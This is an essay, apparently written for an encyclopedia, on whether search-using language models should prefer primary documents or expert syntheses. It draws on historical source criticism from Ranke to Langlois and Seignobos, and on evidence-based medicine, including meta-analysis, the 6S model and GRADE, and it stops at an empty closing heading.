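# Should language models privilege primary sources over secondary synthesis?

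## What counts as a primary source, and where a model chooses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can search the web, write an answer from the pages they find and link to those pages. On most subjects the web holds original documents, such as trial reports, statutes and letters, as well as reviews, histories, news stories and encyclopedia entries about them. The model has to choose which of these to read, which to rely on and which to cite. A source hierarchy ranks kinds of source by how far a reader should trust or prefer them, and the dispute is over which hierarchy, if any, a model should follow.

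A primary source is a document or dataset that is itself the evidence on the question being asked. A secondary source reports, interprets or combines primary sources. A secondary synthesis is a secondary source that draws one conclusion from many primary sources, as a scholarly history does. A tertiary source summarizes secondary sources.

| Field | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
|---|---|---|---|
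| History | A letter, diary or treaty from the period | A later scholarly history | An encyclopedia entry on the period |
| Medicine | A trial report by the people who ran the trial | A systematic review of many trials | A student handbook |
| Law | A constitution, statute, court decision or regulation | A treatise or law review article | No separate class: lawyers count legal encyclopedias as secondary |
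| Journalism | An eyewitness, a court record, an internal memo | Another outlet's story about the memo | A digest of the week's coverage |

### What the labels mean in practice

The label matters to lawyers because only a primary source can bind a court. Stern and Robinson (2018), in *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority*, divide all legal information into primary sources, which articulate the law, and secondary sources. A primary source may be mandatory authority, which a court has to follow, or persuasive authority, which a court may follow if the reasoning convinces it. A Texas ruling is still a primary source when a lawyer cites it in Ohio, but an Ohio judge can decline to follow it. Secondary sources are only ever persuasive, regardless of the author's reputation.

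In medicine, the typical secondary source is the systematic review, which uses a stated method to search for all studies of a question and appraises each one. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies. A review of forty trials adds no new patients, so it is secondary to all of them. In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors calls for "direct references to original research sources whenever possible", because review articles do not always reflect the original work accurately. The committee grants that reviews are an efficient guide to a body of literature. Its rule is about what to cite, however. Medicine often favors reviews as a guide to what to believe, and many schemes for grading evidence put a good systematic review above any single trial.

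American reporters work under a similar instruction. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) includes the line "Use original sources whenever possible" alongside a duty to verify information before releasing it. In journalism, the source is often a person, which is rare in the other fields.

Whether a source is primary, secondary or tertiary depends on how it is used. A 1911 encyclopedia article on Roman law is a tertiary source on Roman law itself, since it summarizes what scholars had written by then, but it is a primary source on what educated readers learned about the subject in 1911. Ithaca College Library's *Research 101* gives the similar example of a modern book on the Boston Tea Party, which is secondary on the Tea Party but primary for a paper on the life of the book's author. The libraries at Washington University in St. Louis tell students that anything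 can function as a primary source if it is the object of the analysis, and Eastern Kentucky University's *Primary, Secondary, & Tertiary Sources* describes all three labels as dependent on how a reader uses the source.

Disciplines also use the terms differently. According to Ithaca College Library, a historian would call almost any scholarly publication secondary to the event it describes, while a scientist calls a paper primary if it reports its authors' own results. A model therefore has to work out the question before it can classify a source. A systematic review, for example, is a secondary source on whether a drug prevents strokes but a primary source on what the reviewers concluded.

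A primary source is not necessarily reliable. "Primary" describes how a document relates to a question, and a document can be the original evidence and still be false, so a reader who goes to the original still has to appraise it. A general's dispatch that inflates the enemy's losses is a primary source for the battle. A company's press release is primary too, though it is much better evidence of what the company claimed than of how the product performs. A trial report remains the original report of that trial after the journal retracts it, which is why ICMJE makes authors responsible for checking their references for retractions. The Society of Professional Journalists likewise asks reporters to identify their sources clearly, so that the public can judge the sources' reliability and motives.

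### From question to cited answer

The simplest design for a model that looks things up is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents fetched for the question. An operator first collects documents, usually cuts them into passages, and stores them in an index. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a query, scores the passages against it, and puts the best few into the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages and attaches citations. Microsoft describes the web search tool it sells to developers as following the same order, retrieving results from its Bing search service before generating an answer.

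A model may also skip the search. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model with the web search tool, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, can decide whether to use it based on the prompt. If it doesn't search, it answers from parametric memory (information learned in training), and a rule about which web pages to prefer doesn't apply.

A deep research agent is a model that searches and reads over many steps and then writes a cited report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the process to a loop with three possible actions: search, fetch and stop. At step $t$ the agent has the user's question $q$, a record of what it has done and a record of what came back, and it picks one action. A search returns the top $k$ results, each of them only a title, an address and a snippet (the few lines of text that a search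 engine shows under a link):

$$R_t = \{(\text{title}_i, \text{url}_i, \text{snippet}_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}$$

A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching, and collects the material in an evidence pool $\mathcal{D}$. When it stops, it writes the report $r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$, where $f_\theta$ is the model with its trained parameters. By this formula, the report depends on the evidence pool as much as on the model, so whatever determines which pages enter the pool also shapes the report.

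Commercial systems use more elaborate versions of the loop. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, splits the work among several copies of its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent analyses the request and plans a strategy, then launches subagents that search in parallel.

### Five points where a source hierarchy can act

A preference for one kind of source can take effect at five points along this route: what the index contains, how the search engine ranks the results, which pages the model opens, which source the model relies on when two conflict, and which source the answer cites.

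Developers already have some control over the first. OpenAI lets them name up to 100 web domains that a search may use, or up to 100 that it may not. Its sample code concerns semaglutide, a diabetes drug. The allowed list has PubMed (the US index of medical papers), the US trial registry, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and the blocked list has Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. These lists rank publishers. They exclude Wikipedia, the best-known tertiary source, but they don't separate primary sources from secondary ones, since PubMed lists both trial reports and systematic reviews, and the health agencies publish guidance based on other people's studies. A list of domains could hardly do better, because whether a source is primary depends on the user's question, and the developer normally writes the list before knowing what that question will be.

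An index can also list an original without containing it. Many databases hold only a paper's abstract, and ICMJE warns that the information in abstracts often differs from the text of the same article. A model that retrieves a trial's abstract has the researchers' own summary but not the full report. Agents also sometimes query the wrong index. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that has the identifier of a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) and looks it up with a Wikipedia search tool. They found this kind of mismatch between tool and subject in 1,163 of the 4,362 steps that MiroThinker-30B, a model with openly published weights, took on GAIA, a set of multi-step questions. On BrowseComp, a test of browsing for hard-to-find facts, they found it in only 72 of 4,666 steps.

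Search engines then rank the results, but not necessarily by how close each page is to the evidence. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's account of building its research system, in which human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources further down, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added rules about source quality to the agents' prompts and reported that this helped. The rules changed how the agents used the ranking without changing the ranking itself. They also concerned quality rather than whether a source was primary, since a personal blog may be primary, secondary or neither, depending on what it contains.

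Opening a page takes time and money, and an agent can try to rely on search snippets instead, which Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. They ran agents on four sets of search tasks and had GPT-5 label the failures in each run. On 100 BrowseComp tasks, GPT-5 found skimming in 20 runs by GPT-5-mini and 17 by MiroThinker-30B. On 100 XBench-DS tasks, it found skimming in none of GPT-5-mini's runs and three of MiroThinker's, but GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 75. Skimming or stopping early can leave a primary source unread even though the search has found it. The exact rates deserve little weight, because a model did the grading and both agents' models are well behind those of late 2026. Sometimes an agent can't read the source because the website blocks automated access, which happened in 392 of MiroThinker's 4,666 steps on BrowseComp.

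Suppose the agent has opened a trial report and a news story about the trial, and the two give different figures. A source hierarchy would determine which figure the agent should use, or at least prompt it to go back and check. Yu and colleagues observe that without one, agents may settle the conflict by relying on whichever source they found early or saw displayed prominently. In their test of two research agents on 100 report-writing tasks each, the judge found neglected contradictions or over-reliance on one source in 10 reports from the agent running on GPT-5 and 23 from the one running on Step-3.5-Flash.

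The model's last choice is what to cite, which can be quite separate from what it read. OpenAI gives developers a full list of the addresses a model consulted as well as the citations in the answer, and notes that the full list is often longer. Anthropic's system separates research from citation by design. According to ZenML, a software company that summarised Anthropic's account, a citation agent goes through the documents and the report after the research is over to find where citations belong. A rule favouring primary sources only at this stage would change the links but not the content. A model could write a paragraph from a news story and then link the trial report that the story mentions, which would look like scholarship and might even be correct. Researchers therefore ask whether the cited document supports the statement (citation support) and, separately, whether it helped to produce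 the statement (citation faithfulness).

The order of the five points matters because a preference for original sources has to apply from the search onwards. Telling an agent to believe the original over the summary has no effect if the agent never opened the original, and it cannot open a document that is missing from the index and that no link leads to.

### The model's answer is a secondary source

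Whatever a model reads, its answer is a new text about other texts. By the definitions above, the answer is a secondary source, or a tertiary one if the model has read only reviews and encyclopedias. ICMJE does not accept references to AI-generated material as the primary source. But as with the encyclopedia of 1911, the answer can also be primary evidence, as it is for a researcher who studies what chatbots tell patients.

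An answer may quote or link to an original, but as a whole it is somebody's account of the evidence, and the model must choose whether to write that account itself or relay someone else's. Suppose again that forty trials have tested a drug and that a team of specialists has published a systematic review of them. The model can read the forty reports and write its own synthesis. It then doesn't rely on anyone else's synthesis, but it must do the reviewers' job of finding every trial, including those the search engine ranks low, judging which were well run, and combining the results. Alternatively, it can read the review and relay the conclusion. Specialists have then done the hard part, but the review may be out of date or mistaken, and the model's answer adds one more retelling of the evidence.

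There are roughly three views on this. One is that the model should read and cite the document that is itself the evidence, and use summaries mainly to find it. Another is that it should rely on expert synthesis, because weighing a body of evidence takes training and method, and a model that does it afresh for each question is likely to do it worse than the specialists did. The third is that the choice should depend on the kind of claim, so the model should consult the statute for a law's wording and a review of the evidence for whether a drug works.

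## The case for going to the original

The view that a reader should go to the document that is itself the evidence owes most to nineteenth-century historians, above all Leopold von Ranke. In 1824 Ranke published a history of the Latin and Germanic peoples in the decades around 1500. In the preface, the first text in *Leopold von Ranke, Excerpts from Selected Works (1824–1881)*, he wrote that he wanted only to show "what actually happened". He drew on memoirs, diaries, letters, ambassadors' reports and eyewitness accounts, and used other writings only if they came directly from such material or seemed to hold original information of equal worth.

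The appendix to Ranke's book had more influence than the book itself. Historians of the period relied heavily on the *Storia d'Italia* by Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman who had lived through many of the events he described. Eskildsen (2019), in *Leopold Von Ranke (1795–1886)*, describes how Ranke examined it. Ranke started with Guicciardini's life, to learn what he could have witnessed and whose interests he had served. Guicciardini was ten in 1492, when the *Storia* opens, so he could not have observed the early events, and his account became useful as a source only after he entered the service of the Medici family in the 1510s. Even for those years, Ranke separated what Guicciardini knew at first hand from what he had borrowed, and compared the borrowed passages with other works. He found that Guicciardini had tampered with his evidence and invented some of the speeches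 that later historians copied as authentic. Ranke excluded any writer who had neither witnessed the events nor passed on anything new.

Ranke did all this with printed books, before he had worked in an archive. He thought so little of the printed histories that he went looking for unpublished records in Germany, Austria and Italy between 1827 and 1831. By 1839, in a foreword now circulated as *The Unity of Truth*, he expected historians to build on "eyewitness accounts, and on the most genuine, the most immediate, sources".

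*Original Knowledge and True Enlightenment* (Braw, 2010) points out that Ranke never gave specific rules of method and worked through one author at a time. Ranke admired the humanist Pirkheimer, for instance, where Pirkheimer described what he had seen, but thought much less of him where he repeated what he had heard.

### External and internal criticism

Later handbooks set out the rules. The German historian Ernst Bernheim gave more than 200 pages of his textbook, *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie* (1903), to the criticism of sources. In his division, historians use external criticism to decide whether to admit a source as testimony at all, and internal criticism to decide whether the events in it really happened. The French historians Langlois and Seignobos made a similar division in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) and turned each half into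 a series of questions.

Historians use external criticism to establish where a document came from. They check whether copyists or printers have corrupted the text, who wrote it, when and where, and whether the writer took it from somebody else. Langlois and Seignobos mention the forger Vrain-Lucas, who offered signed letters from Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene to a buyer who believed they were genuine. Most cases depend on smaller clues. Saint Bonaventure was born in 1221, so he can't have written a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting.

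German universities still teach source criticism. FernUniversität in Hagen gives the example of a medieval papal charter. The student first examines the parchment, ink and seal to find out whether the charter is genuine, then deciphers the script to establish what the text contains. Universität Rostock's student checklist, *Kurzschema Quellenkritik*, lists place, date, author and addressee under external criticism. For a web document, the equivalent would be to ask whether the file is final or a draft, whether the organisation named on it issued it, and whether the text came from another page.

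Passing these tests shows only where a document came from. Langlois and Seignobos complain that people take the word "authentic" as a guarantee of a document's contents, when it refers to the document's origin.

In internal criticism, the critic therefore also asks what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was in a position to know. Meaning depends on time and place. The Latin word *suffragium* meant a vote in classical texts and came to mean help in medieval ones. An author may also lie for gain or to look important, as when Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the massacre of St Bartholomew. Official forms encourage small untruths too, since a clerk who has to certify that a meeting followed the rules may list people who weren't there. To judge what the author knew, the critic asks whether the author could see and hear properly, understood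 what was going on, and wrote it down at once. Langlois and Seignobos would distrust memoirs written years after the events as much as second-hand documents, even when the author was present.

They ask these questions of each statement separately, because a deed of sale can give the right price and the wrong date. They "distrust a priori every statement of an author" instead of waiting for two documents to conflict.

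### Ten copies, one witness

Suppose that ten medieval chronicles report that a fire destroyed a town in a certain year. If all ten chroniclers copied a single account, now lost, the reader has one witness rather than ten, and the other nine mentions add no evidence about the fire. Langlois and Seignobos apply the same rule to newspapers that print the same correspondence, counting a hundred copies of an observation as one observation.

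A little probability shows how much depends on this. Let $H$ be the claim that the town burned, and suppose a chronicler is $L$ times as likely to report the fire if it happened as if it did not. If $n$ chroniclers report it independently, the odds in favour of the claim become

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{reports})}{P(\neg H \mid \text{reports})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times L^{n}$$

If $L = 3$ and the initial odds of a fire are one to ten, ten independent reports multiply the odds by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, which makes the fire almost certain. Ten faithful copies of one report multiply the odds by only three, which makes the probability of a fire about 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but whenever $L$ is greater than one, a reader who mistakes copies for independent reports will be too confident.

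The best clue that two accounts share a source is a shared mistake, because people who work separately seldom make the same error in the same place. Close agreement is also suspicious. Two people who watched the same event will notice different things and describe them in a different order, so accounts that match in every detail probably have a common origin. Langlois and Seignobos conclude that agreement proves more when two otherwise different accounts coincide on a few points. In doubtful cases, they hold that agreement between two statements settles nothing until the historian has shown that the statements are independent.

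Suppose a company announces in a press release that its new battery keeps 90 percent of its capacity after 2,000 charges. Ten websites rewrite the release, all with the same quotation from the chief engineer and the same misspelling of a laboratory's name. A model searching for the battery's lifespan finds ten pages that agree, but by the historians' rule they count as one witness, the company, which has an interest in selling batteries. A model swayed by repetition would make the mistake the rule is meant to prevent, treating the copies as independent confirmation.

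The ten pages can still be useful under this rule. If one reporter also called an outside engineer who had tested the battery, that page contains a second observation, at least on the point the engineer tested. If the company has deleted the release, readers may be able to reconstruct it from the rewrites, much as scholars reconstruct lost chronicles from later ones that used them. A late web page that prints the whole release is more useful for this than an early one that paraphrases it, just as a sixteenth-century manuscript that reproduces a good eleventh-century copy is worth more than a careless twelfth-century one.

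The search doesn't end at the release either. Langlois and Seignobos point out that even a general who describes his own battle is mostly repeating what his officers told him, and they would trace a statement back through each intermediary to the person who made the observation. The press officer who wrote the release was probably not in the laboratory. For the battery's lifespan, the original evidence is the test data. If the data show 80 percent where the release has 90, the model has to find out which is correct rather than settle on 85, since the average of a right figure and a wrong one is also wrong.

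### The argument for language models

Applied to a model that searches the web, the case for originals rests on four premises:

1. Retelling adds error.
2. A model can read originals cheaply.
3. Users can check a claim against the original.
4. In law, the enacted text is what binds.

If the arguments for going to the original hold, a model that finds a summary of a document should open the document, answer from it and link to it.

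**Retelling adds error.** Langlois and Seignobos argue that a second-hand statement is worth only what it reproduces from its source, because "every addition is an alteration". Guicciardini's speeches are an example. But they thought the risk far smaller in writing than by word of mouth, which changes a story each time somebody passes it on. Researchers can measure how often modern authors misreport the works they cite. If authors almost never did, opening the original would seldom be worth the trouble.

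The larger difficulty is that many secondary sources do more than retell. An editor who compares the surviving manuscripts of a work whose original is lost can remove errors that a reader of any one manuscript would be left with. Langlois and Seignobos also hold that one document's statement about an outside fact is never enough to establish it, and that the historian must compare several independent ones. A systematic review similarly compares trials. The premise is therefore a good reason to prefer a trial report to a news story about that trial, but no reason to prefer it to a review of forty trials.

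**A model can fetch a public document in seconds.** Ranke needed years of travel to reach his sources, and *Leopold Ranke's Archival Turn* (Eskildsen, 2008) describes how he depended on archivists, officials and reluctant owners of documents for access. The model's speed is probably the biggest change in the argument since Ranke's day, because the difficulty of reaching originals was always a respectable reason to rely on someone else's account.

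The saving in effort applies only to documents that are online and open to automated readers, and only if the model reads them. An agent that relies on search snippets breaks what Langlois and Seignobos call the rule of context, under which nobody may use a phrase from a text without having read the whole text. Reading also takes less work than criticism. Langlois and Seignobos expect a critic to run through the list of questions more than a hundred times on each page, until it becomes a habit. A model could presumably do that for one statute or letter, but forty trial reports would take forty times as much work, even before combining them.

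**Users can check a claim against the original.** Here too a model has an advantage over Ranke. He noted his sources on every page, but many were in archives his readers couldn't easily visit. As Eskildsen remarks, other historians had to trust that he quoted accurately and left out nothing important. Large published editions of documents later made such work easier to verify. A link to an original makes it easier still, since anybody can follow it. A link to a news story lets users confirm only that the model copied the story correctly.

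But a citation can't reveal everything that might be wrong. Grafton (1994), in *The Footnote from De Thou to Ranke*, argues that nobody can cite every relevant source and that each historian selects and arranges the material differently. He compares footnotes to the diplomas on a doctor's wall, which show that the doctor is competent enough to consult but not that a particular operation will go well. A user who follows a model's link can catch a misquotation but won't notice the three trials that the model never mentioned, and may not be able to follow the statistics in the one it did. The premise also requires only that users *can* check, not that they do. A link that hardly anyone opens still helps an editor or a researcher who audits the answers, though it does little for the person who asked.

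**In law, the enacted text is binding.** This is the most secure of the four premises. Since only primary authority can bind a court, a treatise that misquotes a statute doesn't change the law. Langlois and Seignobos argue more generally that a single document can prove that someone expressed an idea, because the document is the expression, but can't by itself prove that an event took place. The premise therefore extends beyond law to any question about wording, such as what a contract requires or what the battery company promised, because the text can't be wrong about what it says.

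Even so, the model needs the right text. A statute may have been amended since a website copied it (a problem of external criticism), and a word's legal sense may differ from its ordinary one (a problem of internal criticism). A court's decision on what the statute means may also bind later courts, so the model needs to find that original too. Originals don't have comparable authority in medicine, where a trial report doesn't bind anyone and its figures may be wrong about the drug.

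### A discipline for trained readers

A historian might object that this argument appeals to the prestige of source criticism but ignores the training it requires. Ranke and his successors trained students to distrust documents rather than telling the public to go and read them. In 1834 Ranke began his exercises in Berlin, where, according to Eskildsen, students learned to criticise primary sources and then applied the same techniques to one another's papers. Langlois and Seignobos compare criticism to swimming, since a person who falls into the water and follows instinct will drown, and a reader's natural instinct is to believe. They add that specialists who have spent years with one class of documents acquire a knowledge of them that they can't pass on. Someone who opens a trial report without any of this preparation hasn't learned how to assess it.

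Ranke's own record strengthens the objection. Grafton recounts that later historians faulted him for treating the reports of Venetian ambassadors as transparent windows on the past. The ambassadors wrote within rigid conventions, had not seen or heard everything they reported, and often wanted to persuade their readers. F. W. Bierling, a German scholar, had warned of this in 1724. He wrote that ambassadors had to guess at discussions they had not attended and at the intentions of rulers who did not speak frankly. His example was the jurist Hugo Grotius, who as Sweden's ambassador spent his days writing theology and filled his dispatches with Paris street gossip. Ranke's reliance on state archives and the papers of great families also led him to write more about nations and monarchies than about peoples and cultures. If the founder of the school could make these mistakes, a model simply told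 to prefer primary sources can certainly make them, and readers without training do misread original documents.

The defender of originals can reply that a summary needs criticism too, since its author also had motives and may also have misunderstood. A reader who switches to the summary has a second author to assess and often loses the details needed to assess the first, such as who made the observation and how soon they wrote it down. Guicciardini's readers were no safer for relying on an expert. On this reply, the objection is a reason to avoid reading any source credulously, but not a reason to stop preferring originals.

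The defender can add that much of the training in source criticism consists of questions that can be written down. Langlois and Seignobos recommend drawing up one list for all documents, and a developer could put such a list in a model's instructions. Unlike a human reader, a model doesn't get bored partway through a long document. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it would ask the questions well, and a list has limits. Bernheim called it a disastrous error to think that criticism is all a historian has to do, because the historian also has to understand how the facts fit together, and he held that the two tasks can't be separated.

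The reply is convincing when the summary is by someone no more careful than the model, but much weaker when it is by a specialist who has questioned every document and shown the work. Langlois and Seignobos themselves were happy to leave part of the work to others. They thought a historian who found all the documents already edited, classified and examined for authorship would be in as good a position as one who had done it personally. They left the judgement of each author's honesty and accuracy to the historian because they assumed the historian was good at it. On their principles, a model that is worse than the specialist at judging honesty and accuracy has no reason to prefer its own reading.

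## The case for relying on expert synthesis

The most detailed case for preferring a synthesis to the original studies comes from evidence-based medicine, a movement to base treatment on appraised research. A trial of ordinary size can miss a real effect or seem to find one by chance, and a busy doctor has no time to collect and judge all the other trials. So specialists collect and judge them once, by a stated method, and everyone else starts from the result. Wikipedia's editors apply a similar preference when choosing sources for medical articles.

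### The evidence pyramid and the 6S model

Teachers have drawn this preference as a pyramid since the 1990s. *New evidence pyramid* (Murad, Asi and colleagues, 2016) describes the traditional version, which has laboratory science and case series at the bottom. A case series reports on patients who all had the same treatment, with no comparison group. Case-control and cohort studies come next. In a case-control study, researchers compare the pasts of people who have and haven't developed a disease. In a cohort study, they follow treated and untreated people forward in time. Randomised controlled trials rank higher because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should differ in little else. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses are at the top.

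Relying on the single best trial still requires someone to find and appraise the others. Berlin and Golub (2014), in *Meta-analysis as Evidence: Building a Better Pyramid*, describe a school of thought that ranks the best-conducted randomised trial in patients like the clinician's own above other evidence, because, its proponents say, such a trial comes close to a pure experiment. A clinician who takes this view needs that appraisal to know which trial was best conducted.

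The pyramid ranks study designs, while the 6S model in *Accessing pre-appraised evidence* (DiCenso, Bayley and Haynes, 2009) ranks the places where a clinician might look for evidence. Clinicians using it start at the top and move down a layer only when they find nothing suitable or need more detail.

| Layer, from the top | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Systems | Software that matches a patient's record to current evidence |
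| Summaries | Guidelines and clinical reference works covering a whole medical problem |
| Synopses of syntheses | Short accounts of single systematic reviews, often with a commentary |
| Syntheses | The systematic reviews themselves |
| Synopses of studies | Short accounts of single studies that have passed an appraisal |
| Studies | The original reports |

An earlier model had five layers, with all synopses in one. Colleagues asked whether a synopsis of one study should rank as high as a synopsis of a review. DiCenso and her co-authors split the layer because they consider a review better evidence than a single study. PubMed comes after all six layers, as a place to search for studies nobody has appraised.

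The 6S model ranks digests of reviews above the reviews and the reviews above the trials, which is nearly the reverse of Ranke's order. But the ranking mostly reflects how much effort each layer takes to use. Murad and colleagues think its main purpose is to warn readers that the lower layers demand more time and expertise. Being easier to use doesn't make a guideline truer than the trials beneath it. The guideline may also be less current, since reviewers need time to work after the trials come out, and DiCenso and colleagues concede that a synopsis takes longer still. They also had an interest in the model, since their disclosure lists Haynes as editor or developer of several of the journals and databases they recommend.

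### What pooling adds

A synthesis that pools several trials includes more patients than any one of them, which makes its estimate more precise. Even Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher and critic of meta-analysis, writes in *Is Meta-Analysis the Platinum Standard of Evidence?* (2011) that the best justification for the method is that many treatments have small effects, which a single trial may be unable to tell apart from chance.

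Suppose three trials test a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. Each reports an odds ratio, which is the odds of a heart attack with the drug divided by the odds without it. Analysts usually work with its natural logarithm, which is zero if the drug does nothing and negative if it helps. The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial many times. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives $z$, and by convention a result is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

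| Trial | Log odds ratio | Standard error | $z$ | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.20 | −1.50 | 0.74 (0.50 to 1.10) |
| B | −0.20 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.82 (0.55 to 1.21) |
| C | −0.25 | 0.20 | −1.25 | 0.78 (0.53 to 1.15) |
| Pooled | −0.25 | 0.115 | −2.17 | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.98) |

The last row comes from inverse-variance pooling, which weights each trial by $w_i = 1/SE_i^2$ so that precise trials count for more. Here each weight is $1/0.20^2 = 25$, and the weights add up to 75:

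$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i} = \frac{25(-0.30) + 25(-0.20) + 25(-0.25)}{75} = -0.25$$

$$SE(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{75}} \approx 0.115$$

A model that read all three reports and relayed them accurately could tell the user that three trials had failed to show a benefit. That would be correct, but the user would probably conclude that the drug doesn't work, when the trials together suggest that it lowers the odds of a heart attack by about 22 percent.

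*Meta analysis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, mentions an analysis of 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The analysis used cumulative meta-analysis, which pools the results again each time a new trial appears, and found that 25 of the trials had been unnecessary. According to *Meta-analyses*, a review in Swiss Medical Weekly, the technique may prevent delays in adopting treatments that work and help catch harmful ones early.

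Pooling does not remove bias, though. If the same flaw made all three trials overstate the benefit by 0.10, the pooled estimate would also overstate it by 0.10, and the narrower interval would make the error look more certain. The correct figure of −0.15 would give a $z$ of only −1.30. Missing trials can also distort the estimate. A fourth trial of the same size, with a result slightly in the other direction at +0.10, would shrink the pooled estimate to −0.16, with a $z$ of about −1.6. If its sponsor never published it, people pooling the published trials would not know about it. Stegenga gives the example of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, for depressed children. For some of these drugs, the benefits outweighed the risks in the published studies, but the risks outweighed the benefits when Whittington and colleagues added the unpublished studies in 2004.

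Reviewers therefore need a method for finding and appraising studies as well as a formula. Without such a method, even an accomplished scientist can go wrong. In 1986 the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling reviewed the evidence that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds and cited dozens of his own studies, but none of the several published studies that contradicted him. A model that reads whichever trials its search engine ranks highest could make an equally skewed selection, even without a motive to favor one side.

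### Discretion inside a meta-analysis

Stegenga doubts that method removes the reviewer's preferences. A meta-analyst must decide which studies to include, which measure of effect to use, how to score the quality of each study and how to average the results. Each decision leaves room for judgement, so two competent teams can start from the same trials and reach opposite conclusions. In one 2005 issue, the British Medical Journal published two meta-analyses on whether SSRIs are associated with suicide attempts. One found no association and the other found a fairly strong one.

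His best evidence concerns the scoring of quality. Jüni and colleagues (1999) took 17 trials of one treatment and pooled them 25 times, each time with a different published scale for weighting the trials by quality. The scales covered anywhere from three to 34 features of a trial. The resulting estimates differed by up to 117 percent, although the trials never changed. Agreeing on a single scale may not be enough either. When Hartling and colleagues (2009) had five reviewers apply Cochrane's own tool to 163 trials, the reviewers' ratings agreed poorly. (Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews.)

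The choice of measure can even affect whether trials seem to agree. In one of Stegenga's invented examples, an outcome occurs in 50 percent of treated patients and 25 percent of untreated patients in one study, and in 75 and 37.5 percent in another. The studies agree when compared by risk ratio, which is 2 in both, but not by risk difference, which is 25 percentage points in the first and 37.5 in the second.

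All this is a good reason to be less confident in any one meta-analysis, but a poor reason to prefer single trials. Stegenga says his cases show only that meta-analyses can contradict one another, not that they often do. He also doesn't want people to read trials one at a time. He prefers the approach of Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist who combined several kinds of evidence to argue that smoking causes lung cancer. These included the strength of the association, the rise in risk with heavier smoking and a plausible biological mechanism. This approach is also expert synthesis, of a wider range of material, and Stegenga admits that his four problems are even more troublesome for it. A model that reads the 17 trials for itself has to make these decisions too, and it will probably leave no record of how it weighed the trials.

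### GRADE

Many reviewers now record those judgements using a standard system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the whole body of evidence separately for each outcome, because the same trials may provide strong evidence about deaths but weak evidence about quality of life. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* calls what is being rated "certainty" and defines it for reviews as how sure one can be that the estimate is close to the true effect.

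GRADE rates the certainty of evidence at four levels. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, defines "high" as meaning that the raters are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different, "low" means it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means it probably is. Schünemann and Higgins, in Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, give five grounds for lowering a rating and three for raising it. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* lists all eight.

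| Factor | Moves the rating | What the raters look for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies |
| Inconsistency | Down | Results that differ between studies without a good explanation |
| Indirectness | Down | Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in the question |
| Imprecision | Down | An interval so wide that it leaves the answer open |
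| Publication bias | Down | Signs that unfavourable results are missing |
| Large effect | Up | An effect too big for bias alone to explain easily |
| Dose-response gradient | Up | A larger effect at a higher dose |
| Residual plausible opposing bias | Up | Remaining bias that would have hidden the effect instead of creating it |

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low. In this simplified version of GRADE, large effects and dose-response gradients are the main reasons to rate certainty up. Under the NHMRC guidance, each factor can move the rating by one or two levels, but the rating can never fall below very low.

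The rating of a body of evidence can differ greatly from its place in the pyramid. Murad and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of five randomised trials on tight blood-sugar control in hospital patients who were not critically ill. The relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.25, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. Most of the trials also had inadequate blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). The evidence therefore gets a lower rating for both imprecision and risk of bias, even though it comes from the top of the pyramid. No randomised trial has tested hip replacement for disabling arthritis, yet doctors are quite certain that it works.

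Sometimes one original study is enough. Guyatt and colleagues mention a database study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per thousand had gone to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per thousand with a perforated bowel. People who haven't had the procedure very rarely develop either problem in a given month, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of the procedure's harms without a comparison group.

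GRADE still relies on judgement, but it makes that judgement visible. Guyatt and colleagues compare three reviews that required one, two and three serious flaws respectively before rating a study's overall risk of bias as high. They recommend a threshold of one or two, but think it may be impossible to settle which is correct, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. A reader who sees the threshold can at least disagree with it. The certainty rating is also part of a review's finding. A model that shortens "low-certainty evidence suggests that the drug reduces deaths" to "the drug reduces deaths" makes a different claim and leaves out much of what the specialists contributed.

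### When deferring is more rational

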